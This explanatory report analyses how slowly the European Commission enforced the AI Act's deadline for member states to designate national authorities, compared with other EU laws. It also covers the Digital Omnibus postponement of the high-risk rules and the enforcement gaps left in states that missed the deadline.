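The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice, which normally gives the state two months to respond. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, its formal finding that the state is breaking EU law. After another two months or so, it can refer the state to the Court of Justice. The first judgment only establishes the breach. To get a fine, the Commission normally has to write to the state again and win a second case at the Court.

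Infringement proceedings can take years. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) includes a case against Belgium over late payments by public authorities, with a file number from 2019. Belgium lost in court in June 2025, and thirteen months later the Commission had only just sent the letter that comes before a second referral to the court.

Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission ask for a fine the first time it refers a state to the Court of Justice, but only if the state has failed to notify the measures that write a directive into national law. In July 2026, for example, the Commission asked for immediate penalties against Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands over NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. It cannot do the same under the AI Act, which is a regulation, even though Article 70 of the Act also requires states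 to act and to notify. A state without an AI authority could therefore lose its first case and still have time to appoint one before any fine.

### No known case

The July 2026 package covers 12 policy areas, and its only digital item is the NIS2 referral. Five months earlier, Chancellor Merz had described an infringement procedure as a threat, so Germany had presumably not received a letter by then. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports another round of letters on 25 September, but those concerned directives.

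There could still be a case, because the Commission's packages present only "key decisions". The full list is in its online register, which would have to be checked state by state. But letters to a dozen or more governments over the AI Act would probably have made the news.

The Commission was willing to enforce EU law in general. It was pursuing some 2,000 breaches in the year to July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026).

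### Seats for authorities that did not yet exist

On 28 July 2025, five days before the deadline, the AI Office wrote to all member states about two new standing sub-groups of the AI Board, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The letter, the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), asked each state to nominate a technical-level representative and a substitute for each group by 15 September. States that had not yet designated their authorities could temporarily send people from the authorities they planned to designate.

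The same letter reminded states that, under EU product law, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission were meant to attend the first group's meetings. The AI Office was therefore relaxing this rule by letting late states attend. This was sensible because future regulators could start learning from each other before they had any powers, but it also removed one of the few practical disadvantages of missing the deadline.

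### How long the Commission waited under other laws

Two earlier digital laws also required states to name authorities, and the Commission acted much sooner on both. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave states until 17 February 2024 to appoint a coordinator, and the Commission sent letters to six states on 24 April 2024. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator. Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had named one but not given it the necessary powers, which the Commission also treated as a breach.

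On 7 May 2025, less than 15 months after the deadline, the Commission referred four of the six (Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Portugal) to the Court of Justice. It also referred Spain, which had received its letter later in 2024. By the same point after the AI Act's deadline, no state was known to have received even a first letter.

The other law is the Data Governance Act, which covers data sharing and has applied since September 2023. Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds 18 Member States* lists the states that received letters for failing to appoint an authority under that Act. Sixteen of those 18 later missed the AI Act deadline too, which is only slightly more than expected by chance, since at least 22 of the 27 member states were late.

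More recent cases make the silence on the AI Act look less unusual. The European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) includes letters to 13 states that had not set penalties under ReFuelEU Aviation, a regulation on sustainable aviation fuel. The July package includes letters to three states over DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. The closest match to the AI Act is in EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), which lists letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate or notify all their authorities under the EU's deforestation law.

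| EU regulation | What was due | Deadline | Letters of formal notice | Time from deadline to letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Coordinator with powers | 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024, six states | 2 months |
| Data Governance Act | Authorities | 24 September 2023 | 23 May 2024, 18 states | 8 months |
| ReFuelEU Aviation | Penalty rules | 31 December 2024 | 4 June 2026, 13 states | 17 months |
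| DORA | Notice of penalties and powers | 17 January 2025 | 8 July 2026, three states | Nearly 18 months |
| Deforestation Regulation | Authorities | 30 December 2023 | 19 November 2026, four states | Nearly 35 months |
| AI Act | Authorities | 2 August 2025 | None known | 16 months so far, at 5 December 2026 |

The Commission was therefore slow compared with how it enforced other digital laws, but not compared with its other recent cases over regulations. It could still send letters in 2027 without breaking its usual pattern.

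The Commission has not publicly said why it waited. A likely reason is that it was negotiating the Omnibus with the same governments, and suing them over a law it wanted to amend would have been awkward. The number of late states does not explain the wait, because in November 2025 the Commission sent letters to 26 states over an energy efficiency directive with a deadline of 11 October.

### The Omnibus: from a trigger to fixed dates

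The European Commission gave late designation as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules when it proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Recital 22 of the proposal lists "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" alongside the late arrival of technical standards and guidance. According to the recital, these problems threatened to stop the rules from working and to raise costs so much that the original date of 2 August 2026 was no longer justified.

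The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after it had adopted a decision confirming that companies had enough support, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Companies would then have had six months to comply for high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the Commission never took that decision, the rules would have applied anyway, from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

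The trigger for applying the rules depended on help for companies, not on whether states had designated their authorities. The rules would not have applied any sooner even if all 27 states had done so the next day. The Commission cited late designation in its case for more time, but did not use it to decide how much time to give.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 and formally approved the text in June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) drops the trigger and turns the Commission's two latest possible dates into fixed ones. This gives companies certainty, but the rules can no longer apply sooner if the standards are ready early. Recital 40 includes the passage blaming late authorities, almost word for word. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

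| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those on the market before 2 August 2026 |
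| At least one national sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Could supervise systems that a provider built on its own general-purpose model | Sole supervisor of most such systems, including those built within the same corporate group, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
| Designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

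### The designation duty stayed the same

In Article 70, the Omnibus changes only paragraph 8, which concerns the guidance that authorities may give to companies. It leaves the paragraphs on designation, contact points and resources unchanged. Article 113 has new dates for high-risk systems and some new prohibitions, but not for the governance chapter. States that missed the August 2025 deadline therefore got no extension and were not excused for being late.

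The new Article 28(9) softens the effect of a missing notifying authority. Many states already have bodies that approve product assessors under older EU laws, such as those on medical devices. Under the article, these bodies also handle combined applications under the AI Act, unless the state chooses another body. This covers only AI in certain regulated products, and the state still has to make its designations under Article 70.

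In other respects, the Omnibus made a missing authority matter more. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision can now ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months. The request must go through the state's single point of contact, so a state without one cannot make a request. National authorities must also help the AI Office with inspections and with access to public bodies' data.

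Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents that companies keep under the AI Act, and the authority obtains them from the company if necessary. In a state without such an authority, these bodies have nobody to ask, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

### 2 August 2026 in a state without an authority

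Companies in states that missed the deadline had the same duties as companies elsewhere. The prohibitions already applied, as did the AI literacy duty, which the Omnibus had weakened. The transparency rules now applied too. On 2 December, new bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

National authorities also gained their enforcement powers in August, but the Future of Life Institute counted six states that had not designated any authorities as of mid-June. Even Denmark had no supervisor for the transparency rules.

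The AI Office could fill part of the gap, because its powers do not depend on whether a state has designated its authorities. It supervises chatbots built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, including several of the most widely used chatbots, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and act on complaints, so a person in Austria or Croatia could complain to it about one of these systems.

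The AI Office has no such role outside that group. National authorities supervise a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model. They also supervise an employer that buys software to read its workers' emotions, because the AI Office supervises an organisation that uses an AI system only if that organisation, or a company in its group, also provides the system. Under the Omnibus, national authorities also remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, for systems provided by police and border authorities, and for some systems provided by financial firms. They would normally also supervise a small "nudification" app that runs on someone else's open model. In a country without such an authority, a victim of the app would have to rely on the police, the courts or regulators acting under other laws.

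The AI Office was short of capacity too. The Commission had estimated that the Omnibus would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates AI models. Some procedural rules were also unfinished. Those on time limits for fines and on companies' access to case files were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

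Even so, the Commission was ahead of many member states on enforcement. From 2 August it could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

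### Needed time, or a reward for lateness?

The case for the postponement is that companies should not suffer for the failures of governments and standards bodies. Where a notifying authority is missing, some companies may struggle to find an approved assessor. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what "sufficiently accurate" or "adequately supervised" means, and a regulator may later disagree. Applying the rules in August 2026 would have put these burdens on careful companies, while careless ones in states that missed the deadline would have faced little risk of enforcement.

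The argument against the postponement is that it weakens the incentive to meet deadlines. EU law required governments to set up authorities, but most did not do so by the deadline, and the EU then cited their failure as a reason to postpone rules that those authorities would have enforced. States that had met the deadline gained nothing from doing so. The campaigners who signed the open letter of September 2025 had warned that missed deadlines would strengthen the case for a pause, and recital 40 shows that they were right.

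The case that a delay was needed is stronger for the high-risk dates. The standards were late regardless of what governments did, and that alone would probably have justified a delay. People exposed to high-risk systems still lose up to 16 months of protection, but that loss is hard to blame mainly on governments' failure to designate authorities.

The charge of rewarding lateness applies better to the sandboxes. Governments, not companies, must set them up, and the Omnibus gave governments another year without explaining the new date in its recitals. The charge also applies to the Commission's restraint. Postponing the high-risk rules did not prevent the Commission from sending letters over Article 70, which still applied in full. The prohibitions and transparency rules also still needed national enforcers in August 2026.
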